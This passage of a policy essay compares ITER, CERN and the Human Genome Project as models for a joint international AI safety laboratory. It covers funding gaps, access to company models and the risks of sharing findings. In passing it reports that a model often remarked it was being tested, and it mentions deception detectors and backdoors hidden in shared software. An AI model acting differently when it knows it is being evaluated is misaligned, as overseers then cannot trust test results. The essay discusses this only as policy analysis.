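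ITER's managers blame the latest delay partly on factory closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, overoptimistic planning and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before. They also admit to quality failures. The edges of some vessel sectors did not fit together accurately enough for welding, and cooling pipes on the heat shields cracked. Workers finished a three-year repair of the sector edges in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Central management might have caught such faults earlier, but a project funded in cash could still have received defective parts.

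### What the 2013 assessment found

The ITER agreement requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, carried out the third review in 2013 with two other Americans. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes a leaked summary in which they warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

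Madia's team criticised the governments as well as the managers. The ITER council acted only when all members agreed, and political considerations often influenced its votes. According to Science, the team thought this had had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. When an agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes bypassed them and went to its own government's delegates on the council. A dispute over the design had stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months.

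The mix of nationalities among ITER's senior managers and ordinary staff also had to reflect who paid, which helped to produce too many managers. The first two directors-general were Japanese, because Japan had been given the right to fill the post as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor. The second, Osamu Motojima, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best person for a job. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council, replied that Motojima could have done so but had not always resisted political pressure. Iotti also accepted that "inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties".

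The reviewers wanted a new director-general, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule and a single project culture. ITER's council accepted all their recommendations in February 2014. It had not done enough about similar criticism in 2011, but this time the US Senate was threatening to stop paying. Even when a treaty commits a government to a project, legislators still have to vote for the money.

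In March 2015 ITER's council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general and endorsed a plan of action, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on* reported Bigot's estimate that each day spent waiting for a design or procurement decision cost more than $1 million. At that rate, leaving a dispute unresolved for six months until the next council meeting would cost over $180 million.

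The reforms did not save the 2016 schedule, but ITER has done better since adopting its 2024 plan. Barabaschi reports that during 2024 and 2025 the project completed as much work as planned and spent less than budgeted. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine large modules that make up the reactor's core, nearly half a year early. The new schedule is easier to meet because it allows more time, and the hardest tests are still ahead. Even so, the project has improved while its members still contribute mostly parts rather than money, so in-kind contributions cannot fully explain the earlier delays.

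### Which differences mattered

ITER's task was harder than the one CERN started with. CERN's first accelerator was of a familiar type, and its second, though it used a new way of focusing particles, was working by the end of 1959. Later machines took in particles that earlier ones had already accelerated. ITER has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. Its biggest magnet system will store 41 gigajoules, compared with about 1 gigajoule in the record-holding magnet at CERN. Given these technical demands, a single well-funded country might also have fallen behind schedule.

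The way members pay probably made the difficulty worse. A new kind of machine needs frequent changes, and each change at ITER could involve several agencies with their own contracts. The effect should be smaller when the parts are standard or easy to separate. The LHC's detectors, to which many institutes successfully contributed equipment, fit this pattern, as does ITER's superconducting wire.

Management is the best-documented cause of ITER's delays. The 2013 reviewers directly blamed the council's insistence on unanimity for slowing the work and raising its cost. CERN can act when a few members object because it decides by majority vote. But its members could accept being outvoted more easily, since the research had no military use and they could opt out of programmes they disliked. China, Russia and the United States may insist on a veto in any organisation they join.

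When partners join also matters. The United States chose the site and design of the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge accelerator in Texas, before seriously seeking foreign money, and other countries offered little. By October 1993 the estimated cost had passed $10 billion, and Congress cancelled the project after spending about $2 billion. The lack of foreign partners was one reason, along with the budget deficit and doubts about its management.

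CERN and ITER differ in whether members contributed cash or parts, whether there was one management or seven, when partners joined, and how hard the task was. Comparing only these two projects cannot show how much each difference contributed to their results. JET, a tokamak that European countries built together in England, is a useful third case because it was also a fusion project. One central team bought most of the parts from a common budget, and JET produced its first plasma in 1983, about five years after its formal start. This supports the case for cash and central management, although JET was much smaller than ITER and its partners had more in common.

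ITER's members have also kept paying. They may have stayed through two decades of delays partly because they could spend the money at home, and some might have left if they had been required to pay in cash. In-kind payment may have made the partnership more durable but its work slower. Slow work was tolerable for fusion, which nobody needed by a particular date, but AI safety research may lose much of its value if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

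A joint AI laboratory could reduce the damage by accepting only contributions that it can easily replace or combine. Time on a standard computing cluster would qualify, as would a researcher on loan who reports to the laboratory's director. If one country built a model's training software, another prepared its data and a third designed its safety tests, the laboratory would face the same problem ITER had with its vacuum vessel.

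## What the Human Genome Project shows about open results and a private rival

The Human Genome Project, like ITER, divided its work among countries, but its parts were much easier to put together. Its main goal was to sequence human DNA, or read its roughly three billion chemical letters in order. A laboratory in Tokyo could read part of one chromosome while one in Cambridge read part of another, and if either fell behind, the other could carry on. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 without a treaty, a common budget or a joint laboratory.

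Six countries took part in the project: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and, from 1999, China. Funders in each country paid that country's sequencing centres. In the United States these funders were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, and in Britain the main one was the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing.

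The American plan of 1990 budgeted about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all, with completion in 2005. American taxpayers spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That total overstates the cost of sequencing one human genome, because it also paid for maps, better machines and work on the DNA of five other species, including the mouse and the fruit fly.

Two funders wanted the result enough to pay for nearly all of it, so free-riding by the others could not stop the project, though it did cause resentment. In 1989 James Watson, who led the NIH programme, accused Japan of paying too little and threatened to make it difficult for Japanese scientists to use databases and research materials. The project largely gave up this threat in 1996, when it decided to put its data on the internet for everyone.

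### The Bermuda Principles

The decision to publish everything quickly grew out of research on a worm. John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis had mapped the worm's DNA and started to sequence it. Long before publishing a paper, they sent new data to other worm laboratories, which numbered about 100 by the late 1980s. Human geneticists were more secretive, because they were racing to find the genes behind diseases and the winner might get a valuable patent. From 1992 the American agencies required the scientists they funded to release their data within six months.

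In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda, with 99 per cent of the human genome still to sequence. Sulston and Waterston persuaded them to adopt much faster release. The resulting Bermuda Principles, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* summarises, applied to all human DNA sequenced by large centres with money meant for the public good. They distinguished two kinds of data:

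- **Unfinished sequence:** centres should release it as soon as possible. Some would automatically release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters every day, and this became the standard for the whole project.
- **Finished sequence:** centres should send it to the public databases immediately, with notes on what it contained.

To avoid duplication, each centre had to announce which regions it planned to sequence, and an index on the web showed everyone's plans. Under rules agreed in 1997, a claim lasted for at most a year and could cover only about three times as much DNA as the centre had released in the previous year. Without these limits, an ambitious centre could have reserved a whole chromosome and kept others from sequencing it while its own work fell behind.

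Daily release made it harder for the large centres to hoard data. They would otherwise have been the first to see thousands of genes, and could have studied the most interesting ones before anyone else. Instead, a biologist with an internet connection could see the data almost as soon as the centres' own staff. Thomas Caskey, a geneticist, told Maxson Jones and colleagues that virtually every cell biologist he knew started the morning by looking at the latest entries.

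Publication also blocked many patents, because an inventor generally cannot patent something already public. The scientists in Bermuda mainly wanted to prevent patents on stretches of DNA whose function nobody knew. They did not object to companies patenting drugs or tests they later developed from the data. American law let inventors file for a patent up to a year after publication, but many other countries had no such grace period. The German, French and Japanese governments therefore had more to lose from the policy than the American government did.

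Some scientists thought daily release was careless. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the DNA of yeast, stayed away from the Bermuda meeting and later said he needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a non-profit institute, argued that smaller laboratories should not have to follow the practice of the big ones. Releasing data well before publication mattered more than releasing it overnight. The yeast and mouse projects had coordinated their work with slower releases, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the Human Genome Project seldom, if ever, needed data every day.

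### How the funders enforced the rule

The scientists adopted the principles by a non-binding show of hands, but within months the Wellcome Trust and the NIH made rapid release a condition of their sequencing grants. The NIH could not ban patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act, an American law of 1980, lets universities patent inventions they make with public money. It could only declare raw DNA sequence unsuitable for patents and warn that it would watch for attempts to patent it.

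Scientists also put pressure on one another. A centre's sequence counted towards the shared genome only after the centre released it, and at the annual meetings everyone could compare each centre's promises with its results. The director of one American centre called this "punishment by public humiliation".

Countries that held data back risked losing their place in the project. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of eight drug and chemical companies early access to its scientists' results. The scientists could keep data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had privileged access for another three. In March 1997 the leaders of the two American programmes wrote to the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, one of Germany's leading sequencers, also threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12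 million unless he could publish at once. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing groups from the rule. It later found no patent it could trace to the early access, so the companies seem to have given up little.

Japan received a similar letter in 1998, because its funding agency checked finished data before release, a process that could take six months. The agency never changed its policy, but it let scientists in the international project ignore it. China had to accept daily release before it could join. Even so, daily release was partly an aspiration, and in 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months.

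The threat of exclusion worked because the Americans and British could have finished the project without the other countries, whose scientists badly wanted to be part of it. Expelling a member would be harder in an AI safety fund with several equal partners. Such a fund could more easily copy the project's grant conditions, which bind researchers directly and don't require every government to change its laws.

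### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of genes and release its data every three months. When the public side complained, Venter replied that quarterly was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

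The public project and Celera used different methods. No machine could read a chromosome from end to end, so scientists broke DNA into short overlapping pieces, read them, and had a computer assemble them by matching the overlaps. Human DNA is full of repeated passages, which makes it easy to join the wrong pieces. The public project cut the genome into chunks of about 170,000 letters, worked out where each one belonged, and assembled each separately. Celera assembled the entire genome at once, which saved the work of mapping but risked more mistakes over long distances. The public project's leaders had considered this method and rejected it, so without a rival, it might have been some years before anyone tried it on human DNA.

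Celera's announcement put the public project's funding at risk. In June 1998 a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the company had made the project redundant. Venter had already suggested that the public scientists could sequence the mouse genome instead. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH, told the committee that Celera's managers or shareholders might later stop giving data away, and that only the public project was committed to closing all the gaps. He cited the project's daily release of data as evidence that it offered something a company would not. The committee accepted that both efforts should continue.

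The public side then brought the date for a finished sequence forward from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first, by 2001. It concentrated most of the sequencing in five large centres, four in the United States and one in Britain, whose leaders spoke by telephone, often every week. The centres bought the same new machines as Celera, and the Wellcome Trust promised more money. On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their results together at the White House, and they published them in February 2001. The public project finished its sequence in 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

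Competition was probably a major reason for the early draft, since the project had not planned one before Celera appeared. Its effect on the finished sequence is less certain, because Sulston and Waterston had believed even before the Bermuda meeting that the project could finish before 2005, and the new machines would have sped it up anyway. Hurrying also carried little danger, since scientists could fill gaps in the draft later. A company that took a shortcut in testing a dangerous AI system might be unable to correct its mistake.

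### How much Celera owed to the public data

Celera could download the public project's data every day, but the public scientists could not add Celera's unpublished data to theirs. Celera read each letter of the genome about five times on average, while the public project had read each about seven and a half times. Celera combined the two sets of data for the version it published.

In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued that Celera had neither produced an independent genome nor really tested its method. They objected that Celera had taken stretches of sequence the public project had already assembled and cut them into 550-letter pieces, each overlapping the next by exactly half. A computer could easily put such regular pieces back together, so in their view Celera had kept most of the public project's assembly work.

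They tested this on chromosome 22, whose sequence was already finished. When they cut it into regular pieces that covered each letter twice, the computer rebuilt it in long stretches, and half of the sequence lay in stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With the same amount of data in randomly placed pieces, that figure was under 2,000. Even random pieces that covered each letter five times, about as much as Celera's own data, gave only 11,000.

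Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that the test was unrealistic, because chromosome 22 is about 1 per cent of the genome and most of the public data in 2000 consisted of rough fragments containing errors. When they cut up all the public data and allowed for errors, half of the result lay in stretches of at least 6,800 letters. They said that the overall order came from Celera's 27 million reads, which were taken in pairs from the two ends of longer pieces of DNA and so showed which parts of the genome lay near each other. Half of Celera's genome was in connected sections longer than 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the public draft.

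Both sides were partly right. Myers and colleagues showed that Celera's data had improved the order of the sequence, but they admitted that neither of the versions Celera had published was a pure use of its method. Celera had also relied on public maps to place its sections on the chromosomes. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004) describes a later version, which Celera made from its own reads and a small amount of other data. The order and direction of its sections agreed 97 per cent with the nearly complete public sequence. The method could therefore work much better than its critics had feared, but the 2001 version still depended on public data.

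Celera free-rode on the public data, although it also paid for a large amount of sequencing itself. This created a political danger for the public project. A company that can add all the public data to its own can always offer customers at least as much as the public project does, so lawmakers may conclude that they no longer need to fund the public project, even though the company's product depends on it.

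A shared AI safety fund should expect companies to use its results without paying, and should usually welcome this, since a safety method does little good until developers adopt it. But the fund would need to show its backers which products relied on its work, or the companies might get the credit and the fund might lose its budget.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

The contest also gave economists an unusual chance to measure the value of open results. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced first. Celera used its intellectual property to restrict the use of each of its genes for up to two years, until the public project sequenced that gene again and released the sequence.

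A simple comparison of the two groups of genes could mislead if scientists were already less interested in Celera's. But NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that which side sequenced a gene first depended partly on their different methods, not just on how promising the gene looked. The restrictions also ended at different times, so Williams could examine what happened to a gene after it became free to use. She counted later scientific work on each gene and the development of products based on it, particularly medical tests.

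Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent for genes that started with Celera rather than in the public domain, and the result held across several versions of the analysis. The loss persisted after the restrictions ended. One likely reason is that research builds on earlier results, and a gene that scientists neglect at first has fewer of them to attract other teams.

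The estimate compares Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been in the public domain, so it doesn't count any benefit from Celera sequencing some genes earlier than the public project would have, or from pushing the public project to work faster. Without the hope of selling its data, Celera might never have sequenced anything. The study is strong evidence against restricting existing results, but weaker evidence about how to fund new ones.

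This matters for countries that would form a club and share AI safety findings only with paying members. Such a club might promise to publish everything after two years, believing that outsiders would lose only two years. The experience with Celera's genes suggests that some of the loss would last longer. But companies can sell genetic tests, while many safety methods earn nothing directly, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

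### A fixed share for ethics

The Human Genome Project also reserved part of its budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. The organisers feared, among other things, that employers and insurers would discriminate against people with certain genes. The American plan initially set aside 3 per cent for this work and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1992. On an annual budget of $200 million, those shares came to $6 million and $10 million. A fixed share grows with the project's budget, and managers who are behind schedule cannot easily spend it on more machines.

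Critics complained that the programme produced studies but had little power to turn them into policy. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent review of policy on genetic information. Some critics also doubted that ethicists would speak frankly about a project that paid them. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the project ended.

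A joint AI laboratory could reserve money for safety in the same way, and the Centre for Future Generations proposes reserving at least a quarter of certain spending for foundational research. But the genome programme's reserved money mostly funded research on what society should do with the results, so the sequencing could continue whatever that research found. Safety researchers in an AI laboratory might find that the next model was too dangerous to train, so they would need the authority to delay the work as well as a reserved budget to study the risks.

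### Why AI safety is harder to share out

The organisers of the Human Genome Project knew roughly how many letters of DNA they had to read, could divide them by chromosome and could see each year how many remained. Nobody has a similar list of everything needed to make advanced AI safe. Some safety work can be divided easily, such as running an agreed test on fifty models or translating it into fifty languages, and governments could follow the genome project's example there. They could announce who was testing which model, limit how long a tester could reserve one and release results as they came in.

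The project's scientists also had a method that worked. They disagreed about the best way to use it on a whole genome, but in 1997 they could agree on a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters for most finished sequence. They could also give two centres the same raw data and see which found more mistakes. Researchers trying to control a very capable AI system don't yet know which method will work, and the models keep changing while they look for one. They may need several teams to pursue rival ideas, and an index of claimed regions wouldn't help organise that work.

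The project's leaders judged that raw human DNA sequence was safe to publish, but some findings about AI systems could help an attacker. A rule requiring daily release of AI safety research would need an exception for those findings, and a laboratory that just wanted to keep a result for itself could claim the exception too.

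## Could a joint laboratory keep up with private companies?

The public genome project kept pace with Celera partly because its main centres could buy the same sequencing machines. A joint AI laboratory would start from a weaker position because the companies it would have to match spend more on computing than any group of governments has pooled for research.

### The money on each side

CERN's members are paying 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune. The Large Hadron Collider cost more than 4 billion francs to build, according to *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019).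 Even on the earlier plans, the four companies together would spend that much in about three days, at nearly $2 billion a day.

The gap is also growing. CERN had a budget of more than a billion francs in 2012, according to *Enhancing Invenio Digital Library With An External Relevance Ranking Engine* (2012), so its members now contribute at most a quarter more than its budget then. The four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025. A steady income suits an accelerator that runs for decades, but it is a handicap in a field where the cost of staying at the frontier rises every year.

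Some plans for a European laboratory are much bigger than CERN. Juijn and colleagues wanted €31.5 billion over three years, and Belfield cites a July 2024 Euractiv report on a €100 billion proposal. Governments have put up far less. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to *Compute for Good*. The table converts the sums at $1.25 to the franc and $1.17 to the euro.

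| Organisation or plan | Sum | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | €7 billion over seven years | 1.2 billion |
| CERN, members' contributions | 1.23 billion francs in 2026 | 1.5 billion |
| Juijn and colleagues' laboratory | €31.5 billion over three years | 12 billion |
| Capital spending of the four companies | $725 billion in 2026 | 725 billion |

Europe could afford the proposed laboratory, which would cost €10.5 billion a year, or about 0.06 per cent of the EU's GDP. But governments would have to pay about ten times what they now spend on EuroHPC, and the laboratory might still not produce a competitive model.

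### What it costs to train one model

Comparing a joint laboratory's budget with the companies' $725 billion exaggerates the laboratory's disadvantage. Much of that money pays for data centres used to run other firms' software or answer users' questions, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Training a single model takes only a small part of the money.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose an AI processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-4 took around 10²⁵, which comes to

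10²⁵ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million processor-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, that would cost $14 million. A laboratory with an income like CERN's could rent about 88,000 of these processors all year if it spent the money on nothing else. It could easily train a model of GPT-4's size.

Reaching the current frontier is much harder. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues estimated that a computing cluster then planned for 2028 to 2030 could train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. At the same prices, training one model with even the lower amount would cost $140 billion, though better chips will reduce that.

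The final training run is also only part of the expense. Juijn and colleagues point out that companies use their computers to try many ideas in parallel and to generate artificial training data. A company that can test fifty ideas on medium-sized models will probably find better methods than a laboratory that can test five, even if both can afford the same final run.

### Years to build, months to replace

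CERN's founders moved quickly by diplomatic standards. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts about three and a half years from Louis de Broglie's appeal to an agreed treaty and budget. Ratification and construction took more time.

| Project | Starting point | First operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | De Broglie's appeal, 1949 | First accelerator, 1957 | about 8 |
| JET | Formal start, 1978 | First plasma, 1983 | about 5 |
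| ITER | Geneva summit, 1985 | Planned for 2034 | about 49 |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, in September 2026, with other versions such as GPT-5.6 in between. At that rate, OpenAI would release seven generations in the time CERN took to start its first accelerator.

An AI laboratory need not take that long, because it can rent computers and offices while building its own, and a body like EuroHPC needs no new treaty. But even a short delay can leave it well behind its competitors. If the leading company doubles its computing power every year, a laboratory designed to match it on the day of approval will have half as much as the company if it opens a year later, and an eighth if it opens after three years. To make up for a three-year delay, its founders would have to buy eight times as much computing power as planned. They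 would probably do better to choose a legal form that is quicker to set up than to spend years negotiating a larger budget.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, is more optimistic. Its *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, have the means to build advanced AI if they act together. The paper predicts that they will do well in industries that need reliable AI under their own control, because they have strong data protection and a dependable rule of law. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

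Airbus is the better comparison of the two, since it had to win customers from an established American company. European manufacturers founded it in 1970, and it took until 2003 to deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a good design can still find buyers even if it arrives years after a rival's. But a language model that arrives three years late would have to compete with newer models than the one it was meant to match.

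### Seven countries start a smaller laboratory

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission's support. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private venture in "sovereign AI research". Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that it will be a non-profit laboratory that hires its own researchers, chooses its projects and allocates computing time among them. Its shareholder will be a consortium of the participating states, open to other countries.

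The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German technology group Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. It is unclear how much cash the laboratory will receive. If the €1 billion must last five years, that is €200 million a year, about 2 per cent of the yearly budget that Juijn and colleagues proposed.

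The seven governments are also considering an in-kind contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night and, on the assumptions used above, would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's size fourteen times a year. But Libnanews cautions that the value of the hours will depend on which machines provide them and whether enough processors can work together on one experiment. Newer machines may come from the seven "gigafactories" for which the EU invited bids in July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026).

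EFAI's founders would contribute computing time, which would avoid ITER's problem with parts that have to fit together. They have also avoided competing directly with the leading companies by planning to study subjects that are too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors: models that predict how physical scenes change, new training methods, simulation, and tools for scientific discovery. Safety is not on this list, although the laboratory's future director will choose the first programmes. The laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

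### A business test for a public laboratory

A joint laboratory's chances of keeping up with private companies depend on its mission. Sastry and colleagues list several possibilities, including providing computing power to any large research project, building AI for public purposes such as medicine and clean energy, and improving people's ability to understand and control AI. Existing descriptions of a CERN for AI vary so much that RAND, an American research institute, sorted them into five concepts. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) proposes judging each with Porter's five forces, a tool companies use to decide whether a market is worth entering.

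Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard, argued in 1979 that a firm's profits depend on more than its direct rivals. They also depend on whether new firms enter the market, suppliers raise their prices, buyers demand better terms, or people switch to a substitute. RAND recommends using this analysis to find the concept with the greatest value and to see what would make each concept hard to carry out. The table applies it to two missions, but the judgements are not RAND's.

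| Force | Laboratory that builds frontier models | Laboratory that only studies safety |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | Companies with far more computing power | Few, since companies can use its results |
| New entrants | A newcomer with a cheaper method could overtake it | New research groups would mostly help |
| Suppliers | Chipmakers, and researchers whom companies also want to hire | Researchers, and companies that control access to models |
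| Buyers | Customers can choose a better model | Developers can ignore its findings |
| Substitutes | Company models, some of which anyone can download | Company safety teams and national institutes |

A laboratory that builds frontier models would face many difficulties, including hiring. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13 per cent had left for the United States. Google DeepMind was offering the best researchers shares worth millions of dollars. A safety laboratory would need fewer people and face less competition, but companies could keep its staff from studying the most important models.

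Porter designed his test for firms that want a profit, so a poor score doesn't make a project a waste of public money. Governments pay for lighthouses because nobody can earn much from them. The test is more useful for predicting who could make the laboratory fail, and the greatest threat to a safety laboratory would be companies that don't cooperate.

### What safety research needs

Much safety research needs little computing power. Researchers can write a standard for reporting accidents, or try to prove how a simple system will behave, without training a model. The Singapore-led part of the institutes' joint test of AI agents took only 2,808 runs, and qualified reviewers were probably harder to find than computing power.

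Some safety research can start on older models. A team developing a deception detector, for example, can begin with a model that anyone can download. Training two models of GPT-4's size, one with a new method and one without, would take about 14 million processor-hours, so EFAI's planned computing time would cover seven such comparisons a year. Many experiments only adjust a finished model, which takes much less computing time.

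But some dangers may appear only in the strongest systems. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and tests on an older model might not have revealed this behavior. A detector that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, and researchers can't find out without access to the large one. The staff of a joint laboratory would therefore need to run frontier models and, for part of their work, read the models' internal numbers, but they would not need to build the models themselves.

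This division could change if AI systems take over much of the research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they believed the companies were close to fully automating such research. The institute found some empirical support for the claim of rapid progress.

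If AI agents can also run safety experiments, a laboratory's output will depend heavily on which agents it has. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's best unreleased model lets each researcher do the work of twenty, while the best model available to outsiders lets each do the work of two. The company's 50 safety researchers would then achieve as much as 1,000 people working without AI, and a joint laboratory's 300 researchers would achieve as much as 600. Doubling the laboratory's staff would raise its output to the equivalent of 1,200 people, while giving the original 300 researchers the company's model would raise it to 6,000.

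The calculation assumes that people can check everything the agents produce. The automatic judges in the institutes' joint exercise were too unreliable to do this alone. If checking takes most of the time, the number of skilled people will matter more than in the example, and pooling staff from several countries will still be worthwhile.

The Institute for Progress also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and on ways to verify what developers are doing. They could start on both without a frontier model of their own.

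### Access to company models

Companies already cooperate on safety to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has a fund for independent safety research, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that direct relationships between companies allow deeper cooperation than such a forum, including binding commitments and hands-on exchange of expertise. A joint laboratory could seek similar relationships with companies, which would have less reason to treat it as a competitor if it sold no models.

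An agreement would have to cover unreleased models, because the released ones may be months behind what a company uses internally. The laboratory would also need the right to publish serious findings once the company has had time to fix the problem. The agreement would have to require long notice before a company could end it, because otherwise the company could cut off access as soon as it disliked a result.

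The company's home government can cut off access too, as the United States did to the British institute until October 2026. A small country could do little about this, but a group of countries with large markets could legally require companies to give the joint laboratory access if they want to sell frontier AI to those countries' citizens. The governments that called for mandatory testing in September were already moving toward this.

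Merging existing developers, as Brundage proposes, would remove the problem because the joint project would inherit their models, staff and computers. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* would also support bringing Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project if this came with a credible pause, but notes, as a sign of how hard they find it to cooperate, that the companies' leaders did not hold hands at a summit in Delhi. Governments can start negotiating access before any merger.

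### CERN turns to a company

CERN's recent experience suggests how a public laboratory might bargain with an AI company. CERN already stores about a million terabytes of data from the Large Hadron Collider, which should produce ten times as many collisions after its current upgrade, expected to finish around 2030. In its AI strategy, CERN warns that methods requiring a lot of manual work cannot cope with this growth.

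CERN's own scientists were already planning a general model that would learn from the data of one of the laboratory's detectors, much as a language model learns from text. Wuchterl (2025) presented the plan at CERN in *Large Physics Model*. Thirteen months later, on 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop such a model, called Flare.

According to CERN, it will contribute its knowledge of physics, its data and its experience of large-scale computing, while Mistral will contribute its skill in training large models. CERN wanted a company's help even though it already had an idea, the data and some of the computers. This suggests that governments would find it hard to quickly build a team that can train large models, even at a well-funded institution that scientists want to join. However, CERN is a physics laboratory, and an organisation devoted to AI might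 still be able to hire the right people.

In return, CERN is giving Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets as the company tries to compete in frontier science, CNA reported. An AI safety laboratory would need to offer companies something comparable. Its member governments could supply confidential knowledge about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which companies need to test their models properly. The laboratory could also collect accident reports from many developers, or issue safety certificates that regulators in every member country accept.

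CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, wants the whole physics community to share the results, but the announcement contains no licence terms. A safety laboratory should agree on these terms before its staff start work, because a company has more reason to hide a dangerous flaw in its product than to hide a better way to identify particles.

### The mission that survives

A joint laboratory for safety research could keep up with the companies if it had guaranteed access to their models and computing power on the scale planned for EFAI. It would cost far less than a frontier developer and could begin in rented premises. A laboratory that tried to build the world's most capable models would probably start behind the companies and fall further behind, unless governments paid several times what Juijn and colleagues proposed or the leading developers joined it.

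A joint laboratory could catch up on a modest budget if extra computing power stopped producing much better models, or if researchers found a far cheaper way to train them. An enforced pause would also give it time to close the gap. If companies or their home governments refused it access to their models, its members would have to choose between studying weaker, freely downloadable models and paying to develop their own frontier model.

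## Can safety findings be shared without spreading danger?

A joint laboratory with access to the best company models would learn things that could help a competitor or an attacker. Even a shared repository of test results could contain such findings. A shared finding might make a rival's AI more capable. It might also encourage developers everywhere to release stronger systems sooner, which could cancel out the intended safety benefit.

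### What a rival could gain

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how joint safety research could help a rival. Such research is already common. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Universities and companies have rules for working with foreigners, such as checking partners against sanctions lists, but few of these rules deal with the peculiarities of AI. Bucknall and colleagues therefore set out four risks:

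- **Faster progress everywhere:** a method that makes models safer may also make them perform better, as training on human feedback did.
- **A gain for the rival:** the weaker partner may learn more than the stronger one, either from the results or from working with its staff and equipment.
- **Leaked secrets about other things:** to estimate whether AI could shut down a power grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
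- **Sabotage or misuse:** a partner could hide a backdoor, meaning a secret way in, in jointly written software, or use shared computers for something harmful.

They then judged how serious each risk would be in four areas of research. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard way to report accidents. Verification methods let one country check another's claims, for example about how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software.

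| Area | Faster progress everywhere | Gain for the rival | Leaked secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
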